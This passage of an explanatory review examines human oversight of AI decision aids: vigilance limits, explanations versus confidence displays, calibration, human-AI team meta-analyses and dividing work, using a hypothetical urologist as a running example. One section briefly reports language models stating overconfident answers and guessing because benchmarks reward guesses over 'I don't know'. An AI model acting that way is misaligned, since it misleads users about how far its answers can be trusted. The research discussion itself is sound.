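She does best by skipping most opportunities to check, which an observer might mistake for complacency. For the same reason, a statement of confidence could be valuable if it is lower when the software is more likely to be wrong. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which concluded that organizations benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to check.

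Bastani and Cachon also found that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an employer cannot see whether a worker checks, and can only pay her for each case in which no failure comes to light. To make a check worth 2 units of her effort, the payment must be at least

2 / (error rate × 0.8)

because a check improves her chance of being paid by only that small amount. The payment comes to 50 units at an error rate of 5 per cent and 250 at 1 per cent, far more than the harm that the check prevents. In such conditions, a firm may reasonably let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The problem is much smaller if the employer can observe the checks themselves.

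The rule for checking depends on knowing the error rate, but someone who never checks will not find out that it has changed. The hospital might, for example, install a new camera that makes the software less accurate. If the urologist checks one case in 20 at random, the average cost is only 0.1 units per case. At an error rate of 1 per cent she would catch an error about once in 2,500 cases, but at 10 per cent she would catch one about every 250. Some random checking is therefore sensible even with a system that is too good to check every time, although only a busy clinic, or several clinics sharing results, would notice the change quickly.

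### Can people stay alert for long enough?

A common objection to vigilance as a target is that people cannot sustain it. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime radar operators missing signals. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps, and had to respond when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Over a two-hour watch, they missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's later work for her half-hour limit. The *Survey of Human Models* attributes such declines to people's limited supply of attention.

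Participants in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* worried that medical AI would create "vigilance dependencies", in which a system works safely only if people pay close attention all the time. For example, a radiologist might have to cross-check every area of a chest X-ray that the AI highlights. One participant did not want a system that would fill an urgent list with junk.

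Mackworth's result is strong evidence against jobs that consist of watching for rare failures, but algorithmic vigilance can instead mean examining selected cases thoroughly and leaving the rest alone. The urologist's difficulty also differs somewhat from that of Mackworth's participants. A bladder examination usually takes minutes rather than hours, so she has to resist the expectation, built up over hundreds of examinations, that the software's answer will be right.

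Where tiredness does reduce attention, more checking may not be worthwhile. At an error rate of 5 per cent, with the harm of an error and the burden of a check the same as before, a check is worthwhile only if it has more than a 40 per cent chance of catching an error. If a urologist's chance falls from 80 to 30 per cent by the end of a long clinic, each check prevents 1.5 units of harm, less than the 2 needed to justify it, so she needs a break more than a reminder to concentrate.

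The participants in the healthcare study also suggested reversing the roles, with the AI checking medical scans after a person has read them. Software doesn't get tired, and a clinician who has already formed her own opinion can compare the AI's answer with it. The effect of this arrangement on results should be judged separately from its effect on her attention.

### What if people cannot recognize the errors?

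Alertness is of little use to someone who cannot tell that an answer is wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out that a person fully complements an AI system only if she follows every right recommendation and overrides every wrong one, and that experiments show people often cannot do this. Measures meant to help have had mixed results. Among the experiments they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis counted seven in which a measure improved appropriate reliance, five in which it did harm and six with no clear effect.

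Jakubik and colleagues found signs of harm in a pilot study with 121 online participants. Each decided on 12 loan applications with advice from an AI that was correct on 8 of them. Those who also saw the AI's estimate of how much money each choice would make or lose tended to follow its advice more, particularly when it was wrong. Such an estimate gives a lender no independent way to check whether the AI is right.

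These results may understate how well trained professionals recognize errors. The loan study did not require lending experience, and 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments used novices. In the mammography experiment, experience helped radiologists a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, but not enough to make them right most of the time.

If people catch only 10 per cent of errors when they check, and the harm and cost are as before, checking is worthwhile only when the system is wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Telling such people to be more vigilant mostly wastes their effort. They need better evidence, such as a biopsy when a patch is doubtful. If a biopsy costs 10 units and catches 95 per cent of the software's errors, it is worth doing when the software has more than a 10.5 per cent chance of being wrong about the patch.

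The right target depends on what a person can find out. For a urologist who can order a test, vigilance means recognizing when the software's answer is doubtful enough to justify one, even if she doesn't know that the answer is wrong. A lay participant who has the same facts as the AI and can't get more may have no useful form of vigilance beyond learning how accurate the system is and following it if it is more accurate than she is.

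### When overriding the system lowers accuracy

People who look for errors will sometimes see errors that are not there. With yes-or-no answers, a person improves on the system only if she corrects more wrong answers than she reverses right ones:

(1 − a) × share of wrong answers rejected > a × share of right answers rejected

This gets harder as the system improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to reject by mistake. The table assumes that she rejects 40 per cent of wrong answers, roughly the rate in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

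| System's accuracy | Wrong answers she corrects per 1,000 | Share of right answers at which her reversals cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 10% |
| 90% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.4% |

The recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* may have failed this test. Dell'Acqua blamed their worse results with better AI on a loss of effort. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws almost the opposite lesson, that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one, because the better AI would have been 85 per cent accurate on its own and the recruiters' interventions reduced this to 74 per cent.

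If each decision was a simple yes or no, the recruiters must have reversed at least 11 of every 85 right recommendations, or 13 per cent, even if they corrected none of the wrong ones. Collins notes that the experiment's preregistration highlighted a measure of quality other than the decision to interview a candidate, so the figures do not show how well the recruiters did their work as a whole. The two interpretations are also compatible, because a recruiter who pays little attention can still override the AI, and is likely to do it badly.

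The rule for checking should also account for mistaken reversals. With an error rate of 5 per cent and the original figures, each check prevents 4 units of harm and itself counts as 2 units, so the net benefit is 2. If reversing a right answer also does 100 units of harm, this benefit disappears once checking leads the person to reverse more than about 2.1 per cent of right answers. Someone who checks often should therefore still require good evidence before overriding an answer.

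This objection defeats vigilance defined only as suspicion. Zerilli and his co-authors include reliance in their definition, so they can accept that a person should usually defer to a much better system. But they would also have to accept that some people should never override the system on some tasks, and never overriding is hard to describe as a midpoint.

Even the better of the two urologists overrode the software too freely. She corrected 8 of its 20 wrong answers (40 per cent) but rejected 12 of its 180 right ones (6.7 per cent), so she did worse than the software would have done alone. She would have beaten it if she had caught the same 8 errors and rejected no more than 7 right answers.

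## Which helps more, an explanation or a statement of confidence?

A urologist who overrides her software too freely needs a way to tell its wrong answers from its right ones. The software could explain each answer, for example by highlighting the part of the image that influenced it most, or it could state how likely the answer is to be right. Zerilli and colleagues expected stated confidence to improve vigilance more than explanations would. Most experiments support their doubts about explanations, although a few kinds work very well. Stated confidence helps people decide which answers to doubt, but that improves their decisions only if they can then find out more.

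### Explanations that make advice more persuasive

In early studies, people who saw an AI's explanations were more accurate than people working alone. This doesn't prove that explanations improve decisions, because the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. Anything that made people follow this AI more would have raised their accuracy, even if it taught them nothing about when the AI was wrong.

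Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer (for reviews) or a short argument that one of the researchers had written (for logic questions).

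Adding an explanation to the AI's answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw the words behind the answer highlighted. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Highlights a researcher chose by hand did no better, so the low quality of automatic explanations probably doesn't explain the result.

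The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its explanation did about 5 per cent better than those who saw only its confidence. The AI made most of these mistakes on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to be careful after seeing a few obvious mistakes.

People liked the explanations more than their results justified. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the hand-picked highlights rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. A hospital that let its urologists vote on which display to use could easily choose one that did not improve their accuracy.

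Seeing how a whole model works can also increase over-reliance. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* compared decisions made with an interpretable model and with a "black box", whose workings are hidden. After accounting for participants' prior beliefs, it found that interpretable models can lead people to rely on them more than the available information justifies.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

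*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Highlighting the words that led the AI to its answer seldom shows whether the answer is right. The person feels reassured when the highlighted words match what she already thinks, and she can often explain the difference away when they don't.

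Their example of a useful explanation is a route drawn through a maze. If an AI claims only that a maze has a route from entrance to exit, a person has to trust the claim or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall. Some problems in computer science similarly have solutions that take a very long time to find but very little time to check. The drawing helps less when the AI is wrong, because a line that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no route.

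On this view, an explanation can help without accurately describing the AI's reasoning. For example, a quotation from a trusted encyclopaedia lets a reader verify the answer to a factual question, whether or not the AI used the quotation to produce that answer.

Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the team did better than either the person or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and none gave clear evidence that explanations had produced this complementarity.

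The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. One of the five successes is also doubtful. It comes from a quiz experiment that Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed among the studies without complementarity. The quiz AI was better than top trivia players, and the experimenters had not reported its exact accuracy on the questions they used.

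Stronger evidence comes from experiments that varied how hard an answer was to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was the route to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

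| What the researchers changed | How often people accepted wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Highlighted the route in a small or medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted the route in a large maze | Less often |
| Wrote the route as directions ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it | More often, and about as often as with no explanation |
| Turned the highlighted route blue after it crossed a wall | Never, among 15 people |
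| Paid 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent | Less often |

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Following the AI's highlighted route takes about as much effort as solving a small maze, but much less than solving a large one. The written directions gave the same route, but people had to trace them step by step.

An explanation that makes checking easier can also make it worthwhile to check a more reliable system. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile when the error rate was above 2.5 per cent. An explanation that cut the effort of a check from 2 units to half a unit would lower this threshold to about 0.6 per cent, so a system that was wrong 1 per cent of the time would be worth checking. Highlighting words in a review doesn't make checking easier, because a careful reader still has to read the rest.

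Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations. A program that can detect that its route crosses a wall could fix the route instead of colouring it blue, so the perfect result in the table mainly shows that people reject answers they can see are wrong. A language model can give a plausible argument for a wrong answer, with no visible error. And no explanation lets a judge verify that a defendant will commit another crime, because that depends on future events.

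In the bladder clinic, an outline is useful because it shows the urologist where to look. If the software also highlighted the redness that led it to classify a patch as cancer, she would learn little, because inflammation is also red.

### Explanations that invite second-guessing

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Allocators, the employees who decide how many of each product to send to each shop, received recommendations from two models. They were less likely to follow the model that they could understand.

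Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes two models that gave allocators recommendations. For half of the decisions, the recommendation came from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which any allocator could understand. For the other half, it came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of data, along with promotions and holidays, in ways they could not follow. The allocators accepted more of the second model's recommendations and did better with them, although the two models performed similarly. When they overruled the simple model, shops ran out of stock more often and sold less.

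Interviews with 14 employees, ten of them decision makers, suggested that allocators made up stories about why the simple model had recommended a number, and that these stories often led them to overrule it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". An allocator who knows that a model only averages recent sales can nearly always think of something it leaves out, such as next week's holiday. Even if she is right about the omission, she may choose a worse number than the model's.

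The allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the complex model. The researchers think that this reassured the allocators, and that the extra acceptance came from their colleagues' involvement combined with their own inability to question the model. The experiment therefore cannot show the effect of transparency by itself. A cleaner test would give people the same model with and without an explanation.

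In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 online participants to forecast how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. Some saw charts of how a forecasting model used each factor, such as temperature and time of day. Among the 180 who had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own, 63.9 per cent of those who saw the charts chose the model, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who did not. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1 to 73.9 per cent. Dietvorst and colleagues had earlier found the same effect on a different task.

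The small effect of the charts could easily be due to chance, but the experiment had too few participants to rule out a larger one. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 18. People who saw the charts also made slightly smaller errors (108.8 bicycles on average, against 115.9), but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect of this size reliably. The charts may also have been a weak form of help, because participants saw them before they knew they would have to choose, and the charts described the model's general logic rather than the reasons for any one forecast.

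Explanations increased acceptance among Bansal's online workers and barely changed it among Bohlen's, while Tapestry's allocators accepted less advice from the model they understood. Experience may account for some of the difference. An allocator with years in the job can raise many objections to a plausible explanation that someone who knows little about the task cannot. In both cases, acceptance depends more on how people react to the explanation than on whether the answer is right.

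### What a confidence figure is worth

To test whether a system's confidence is well calibrated, developers group its past answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. If answers with a stated confidence of about 80 per cent were right only 60 per cent of the time, the system is overconfident at that level. Developers can often fix this by displaying the observed figure, 60 per cent, instead. Bansal and colleagues had to make this kind of correction because their AI's original confidence scores were poor. The method requires past cases with known answers, and it can fail if new cases differ from the old ones.

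Even well-calibrated confidence figures may not help a urologist choose which answers to check. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time would be well calibrated if it gave every answer a confidence of 95 per cent.

The same overall error rate of 5 per cent could consist of 90 per cent of cases with an error rate of 1 per cent and 10 per cent of cases with an error rate of 41 per cent:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%

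If the software's stated confidence separates these groups, the urologist can check only the doubtful tenth. The table uses the original figures. Each check counts as a loss of 2 units and catches 80 per cent of errors, and each uncaught error counts as a loss of 100 units.

| What she checks, out of 1,000 cases | Errors caught | Harm prevented | Cost of checking | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
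| All 1,000 | 40 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The 100 doubtful cases | 33 | 3,280 | 200 | 3,080 |
| The 900 other cases | 7 | 720 | 1,800 | −1,080 |

Checking every case gains an average of 2 units per case, and checking only the doubtful tenth gains about 3.1. The urologist who checks selectively lets more errors through, about 17 instead of 10, but she does better overall because 900 extra checks would use up more units than they would save by catching seven more errors. If each error did 1,000 units of harm, she should check every case.

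Real systems can make most of their errors on the answers they give with the lowest confidence. In both of Bansal's review tasks, the AI made eight errors on 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence, an error rate of 28 per cent compared with 4 per cent for the other 25. Someone with time to check only half of the answers could have looked at nearly all of the errors by choosing the low-confidence half.

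### When confidence improves decisions

Pilots in a simulator handled icing better when they could see how confident their decision aid was. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter gave 30 flight instructors an aid that detected icing. Half were told only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice, switched to a different response more often when their first was not working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better.

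Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found no such improvement in results. Their 72 online participants predicted whether people in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000, using eight facts such as age, education and occupation. Participants made a prediction and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Some saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The AI was right in 75 per cent of cases, and participants working alone were right in 65 per cent.

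Participants who saw the AI's confidence chose its answer more often when that confidence was above 80 per cent, while those who did not see it chose the AI's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Seeing the AI's confidence therefore made participants' trust better calibrated, but it did not make their final answers more accurate.

When the AI's confidence was high, participants mostly agreed with it already, so there were few answers to change. When its confidence was low, the AI was often wrong, so participants had good reason to doubt its answers. But these cases were hard for people too, and participants' own answers were less accurate than the AI's at every level of confidence.

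A short calculation shows why doubt is not enough. Suppose the AI's confidence in a yes-or-no answer is 60 per cent, the person is right on 55 per cent of such cases, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

(0.60 × 0.45) / (0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.55) = 0.55

so she should still accept its answer. If she is right on 70 per cent of such cases, the chance falls to 39 per cent and she should overrule it. Low confidence is a reason to override the AI only where she is the more accurate of the two. Otherwise it is a reason to look for more evidence.

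To improve on the AI's decisions, a person needs information that the AI lacks and that is relevant to its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues told some participants that they had one important fact that the AI lacked, the marital status of the person being assessed. This made no significant difference to the teams' overall performance. The AI was 83 per cent accurate on a standard test without that fact and 84 per cent with it, so the other facts apparently provided most of the same information.

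The flight instructors may have benefited from seeing the aid's confidence because they had better evidence of their own. When the confidence was low, they could check whether the aid was wrong by watching how the aircraft responded to what they did. A urologist has a similar advantage if she can take a biopsy when the software's confidence in a patch is low.

Zhang and her co-authors also compared confidence with explanations by showing nine further participants a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction. These participants chose the AI's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low, as did people without help. With nine people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but its result agrees with Bansal's much larger study, in which showing explanations as well as confidence had no detectable benefit over showing confidence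 alone.

Stated confidence is therefore more helpful than an explanation for deciding which answers to doubt, but people need something they can check, such as a route or a source, to find out whether a doubtful answer is right. Bansal and colleagues tested a version of this combination. When the AI's confidence was high, it explained only its own answer, and when confidence was low, it also gave the case for the next most likely answer. People then agreed with the AI less on low-confidence cases but were not significantly more accurate overall. Seeing highlighted words for both answers may have made them doubt the AI without helping them work out which was right.

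### Confidence in the words of language models

A chatbot's answer often gives readers both an explanation and, through its wording, an impression of how certain it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared people's confidence in the answers with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its own answer.

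People overestimated how often the models were right. They were also more confident after reading longer explanations, even though those answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people's estimates became more realistic, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Those participants judged how likely an answer was to be right. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested whether hedges affect what people do by having 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

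Hedges are useful only if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. A chatbot that adds "I may be mistaken" to every answer is no more helpful than software that reports 95 per cent confidence in every case. Words are also less precise than numbers, since "probably" may mean 60 per cent to one reader and 90 per cent to another.

The evidence on whether language models are well calibrated is mixed. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) reports that the model's internal probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test before OpenAI trained it to be a helpful assistant, but matched less well afterwards. Chatbot users usually don't see these probabilities. If they ask how sure the chatbot is, it writes a figure the same way it writes the rest of its answer, and that figure may not match the model's internal probability.

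*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025), a set of very hard academic questions, asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The models often stated high confidence in wrong answers, and their typical calibration error was more than 70 percentage points. These results overstate the problem for ordinary use, because the set includes only questions that leading models had failed. Even a model that was well calibrated in general would look overconfident on such questions.

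Models may be overconfident partly because of how developers score them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores will tend to produce models that guess.

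Models can differ greatly in this respect. OpenAI's summary of that paper compares two of its models on hard factual questions. The older, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 per cent of them, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer, a small version of GPT-5, declined 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. When the newer model answered, it was right about 46 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the older one. Its answers therefore deserved more trust, even though it got slightly fewer questions right.

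Developers have since released much stronger models, and further training can improve calibration or damage it. A chatbot's confidence percentage is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked its percentages against the right answers on similar questions. For a user who cannot check them, a link to a source she can read is usually more useful.

### Feedback on past performance

A system could continuously show people how well it has been doing, as Zerilli and colleagues recommended, instead of stating its confidence in each answer.

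*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared outcome feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 participants. People estimated the chance that a couple who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, and could revise their estimates after seeing the AI's. Some saw which facts most influenced the AI's estimates, either overall or for that couple. Some also learned after each estimate what the couple had decided.

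Feedback increased the weight people gave to the AI's advice more reliably than explanations did, but neither improved their accuracy much, partly because feedback also encouraged extreme responses. If a participant's own estimate was 40 per cent and the AI's was 60, she might overshoot the advice and answer 75, or move away from it and answer 30. People who followed the AI and then found that their own first estimate had been closer relied on the AI much less for later couples, and often went against its advice.

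This was an overreaction, because a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If the AI gives a couple a 70 per cent chance of a second date and they decide against one, the forecast may still have been good, since three in ten such couples should do the same. A running score over many cases would be steadier than the single outcomes that Ahn and colleagues showed, and might cause fewer of these swings, although their experiments did not test this.

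Even frequent feedback may not teach people which answers to doubt. After each of 20 practice cases and 40 real ones, participants in Zhang's experiment learned whether the AI had been right. Those who never saw its confidence still chose its answer about equally often on easy and hard cases. Sixty cases apparently weren't enough for them to learn where the AI was weak, whereas a confidence figure gave the other participants this information straight away.

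A hospital can also use feedback to test whether the confidence figures are right. If it has 100 past answers with a stated confidence of 99 per cent, it should expect about one error, and five would suggest that the figure is too high. A single accuracy score for all cases could hide this, so the hospital should report results separately for each level of confidence. It would also have to follow up patients whose scans seemed clear, because otherwise it would learn about needless biopsies much sooner than about missed cancers.

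### The danger of confident errors

People who use a system's stated confidence to decide what to check are most likely to miss the errors it makes with high confidence. Bansal and colleagues call these errors "unknown unknowns" and suggest that participants found them difficult and time-consuming to identify. These errors may also do lasting damage to people's trust in the system.

Bad calibration can make selective checking worse than checking everything. Suppose the software still makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, but 27 are among the 900 answers marked almost certain and only 23 are among the 100 marked doubtful. Checking only the 100 doubtful answers now gains 1.6 units per case, averaged over all 1,000 cases, compared with 2 for checking everything. The urologist would skip the other 900 because their displayed error rate is 1 per cent, but their true rate is 3 per cent, which is high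 enough to make checking them worthwhile.

Good calibration reduces this danger but does not remove it. If 900 answers are each 99 per cent likely to be right, about nine will be wrong, and a urologist who never checks them will miss every error. These errors may also be more serious than average, for example if the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer about a rare and aggressive tumour that was missing from its training images.

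Random checks can reveal a change in the overall error rate or show that the 99 per cent figure is wrong. If the urologist checked 45 of the 900 confident answers, she would lose 90 units on the checks and prevent 36 units of harm on average. The net loss of 54 units is less than 2 per cent of what she gains by checking the doubtful cases.

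## Does dividing the work beat giving advice?

When a system gives explanations and confidence figures, it still answers every case, and a person still sees its answer and makes the decision. On average, such pairs do better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Another approach is to divide the work, so that the system handles some cases, or some parts of each decision, and the person handles the rest. In theory this can beat either one working alone, but few experiments have tested it directly, and how well it works depends heavily on who decides which cases go to the person and which to the system.

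### Teams that do worse than their better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives averages as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. A negative figure means the team did worse.

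| What the team was compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that involved creating something | 0.19 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | 0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

In a typical experiment, either the person or the AI would have done better alone than the two did together, at least on the outcome the researchers measured. These teams look successful if they are compared only with people working alone.

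Creative tasks did significantly better than decisions, but they supplied only 34 results, and their average could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally. A person can supply the idea for a picture or a report and let the AI fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers.

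The person's own skill also seems to matter. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. On pictures of birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. Part of the explanation may also be that the person had the final say in more than 95 per cent of the systems, and sticking too closely to your own answers does much more harm when the AI is better than when you are.

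The meta-analysis is therefore mostly evidence about advice, since only three of its experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but that comes from four results, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.42 to 0.87.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer analysis that covers generative AI. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the figures, and they can add new studies as these appear. The first published run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (0.53) and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). The negative figure comes from only 171 results, because most researchers never measured the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the experiments that least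 fit the overall pattern.

In the new data, teams did better where people and AI divided the work, whether they were compared with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect from this. The new association may also be misleading, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for how many they made. The automated method adds some risk of error too. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, and an auditing agent agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include.

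Explanations were also associated with better results in the new data, but only when human-AI teams were compared with people alone. This is what one would expect if explanations mainly make advice more persuasive.

### Dividing a decision into parts

A 2019 proposal gave a fuller account of dynamic task allocation, one of the two measures that Zerilli and colleagues favoured in 2022. It starts from the premise that the monitoring difficulties Bainbridge described are permanent. If people will always stop checking a machine that is usually right, designers should avoid giving them the job of checking it. They should instead break a decision into parts, automate the parts that a machine does best, and leave the person with work that needs their attention.

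Border control is one of its examples. An automatic gate can check passports while customs officers and sniffer dogs look for drugs. The officers don't monitor the gate or get advice from it about luggage.

The proposal sets out six principles:

| Principle | What it asks of designers |
|---|---|
| Division of labour | Make clear which parts of the decision belong to the person and which to the machine |
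| Complementarity | Give each part to whichever does it better, and keep people from interfering with the machine's part |
| Dynamism | Let control pass back and forth where both can do the work safely |
| Co-evolution | Let users adapt the system as their needs change |
| Pragmatism | Fit the system to existing practices, even old-fashioned ones |
| Context-sensitivity | Decide case by case which principles matter most |

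Complementarity here means dividing the work so that, in many cases, the person never sees the machine's output. This prevents her from making good answers worse, as Dietvorst's participants did when they could adjust a model's forecasts without limit, but it also prevents her from catching bad ones.

The proposal therefore requires the automated parts to be nearly perfect when the stakes are high. If the passport gate made a mistake once in 50 travellers, someone would have to monitor it, which is the job that dividing the work was supposed to eliminate. Breaking the decision into smaller parts makes the requirement easier to meet, since a machine that could not run a whole border may still be able to match a face to a photograph.

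The proposal describes this standard as "near perfect (better-than-human)", but a system can be much better than people and still be far from perfect. An algorithm might predict which prisoners will reoffend better than any judge and still be wrong a quarter of the time. Being better than people is a good reason to give the machine the task, but whether it also needs watching depends on its error rate and on what a check would catch. With the costs used earlier, a machine needed watching unless its error rate was below 2.5 per cent.

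The proposal also allows plainly unreliable machines, on the grounds that people will keep checking them. This is doubtful, because the 1993 flight simulator experiment found no clear evidence that people watch consistently poor automation more closely than better automation. People may stay alert to an unreliable machine only if it is erratic or fails conspicuously.

### A system that could accept claims but not decline them

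The proposal's main case is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers everyone in the country for injuries from accidents, regardless of fault. It receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96 per cent of them. Staff used to process every claim at least partly by hand. In 2018 the corporation planned to automate the simple ones, using statistical models that drew on 12 million earlier claims.

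The system would first check that a claim form was complete, and then look for words that matched a known type of accident, such as a fall or a rugby injury. If the claim passed both checks, a model would estimate the probability that it deserved approval, and the system would accept claims with a high enough score. It would score the rest for complexity and accept the simple ones, such as a claim for a cut that needed stitches. Staff would handle the complex ones, such as a car crash with several severe injuries and post-traumatic stress, along with any claim that failed either of the first two checks.

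The system could not decline a claim, so its mistakes could cost the corporation money but could not deprive an injured person of cover. Automation can be much less accurate when it can make only the less serious kind of error, so this limit greatly reduced the need for near-perfect accuracy. The division also leaves the hard decisions with people. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, argue that people should sign off on consequential decisions because an AI system cannot bear responsibility for them. Under the New Zealand plan, a person would have made every decision to decline a claim.

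Dividing the work this way can still influence the staff who handle the remaining cases. Suppose that 4 of every 100 claims deserve to be declined, and the system accepts 80 of the good ones. Staff now see only the other 20 claims, and a fifth of those deserve to be declined. A clerk who notices this may start to treat the fact that a claim was sent to her as evidence against it. She would be right that these claims are worse on average, but she could easily turn down an honest claimant whose accident was merely unusual.

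Nobody looks at the accepted claims either, so if fraudsters learned which words got a claim accepted, the corporation would find out only by auditing a random sample of accepted claims.

The New Zealand system also had no way to pass control back and forth. The 2019 proposal calls this reasonable, because staff had nothing to gain from taking over stitched cuts.

### Passing control back and forth

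When a person and a machine can both do a task, occasionally returning it to manual control can make the person better at monitoring the machine. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, using the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 experiment. The experiment had three 30-minute sessions, with automation again handling the gauges.

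In the middle of the second session, some participants took over the gauges for ten minutes and then handed them back to the automation. Everyone in one group did this, but in another group only those who had been monitoring poorly did. The gauges stayed automated throughout for everyone else.

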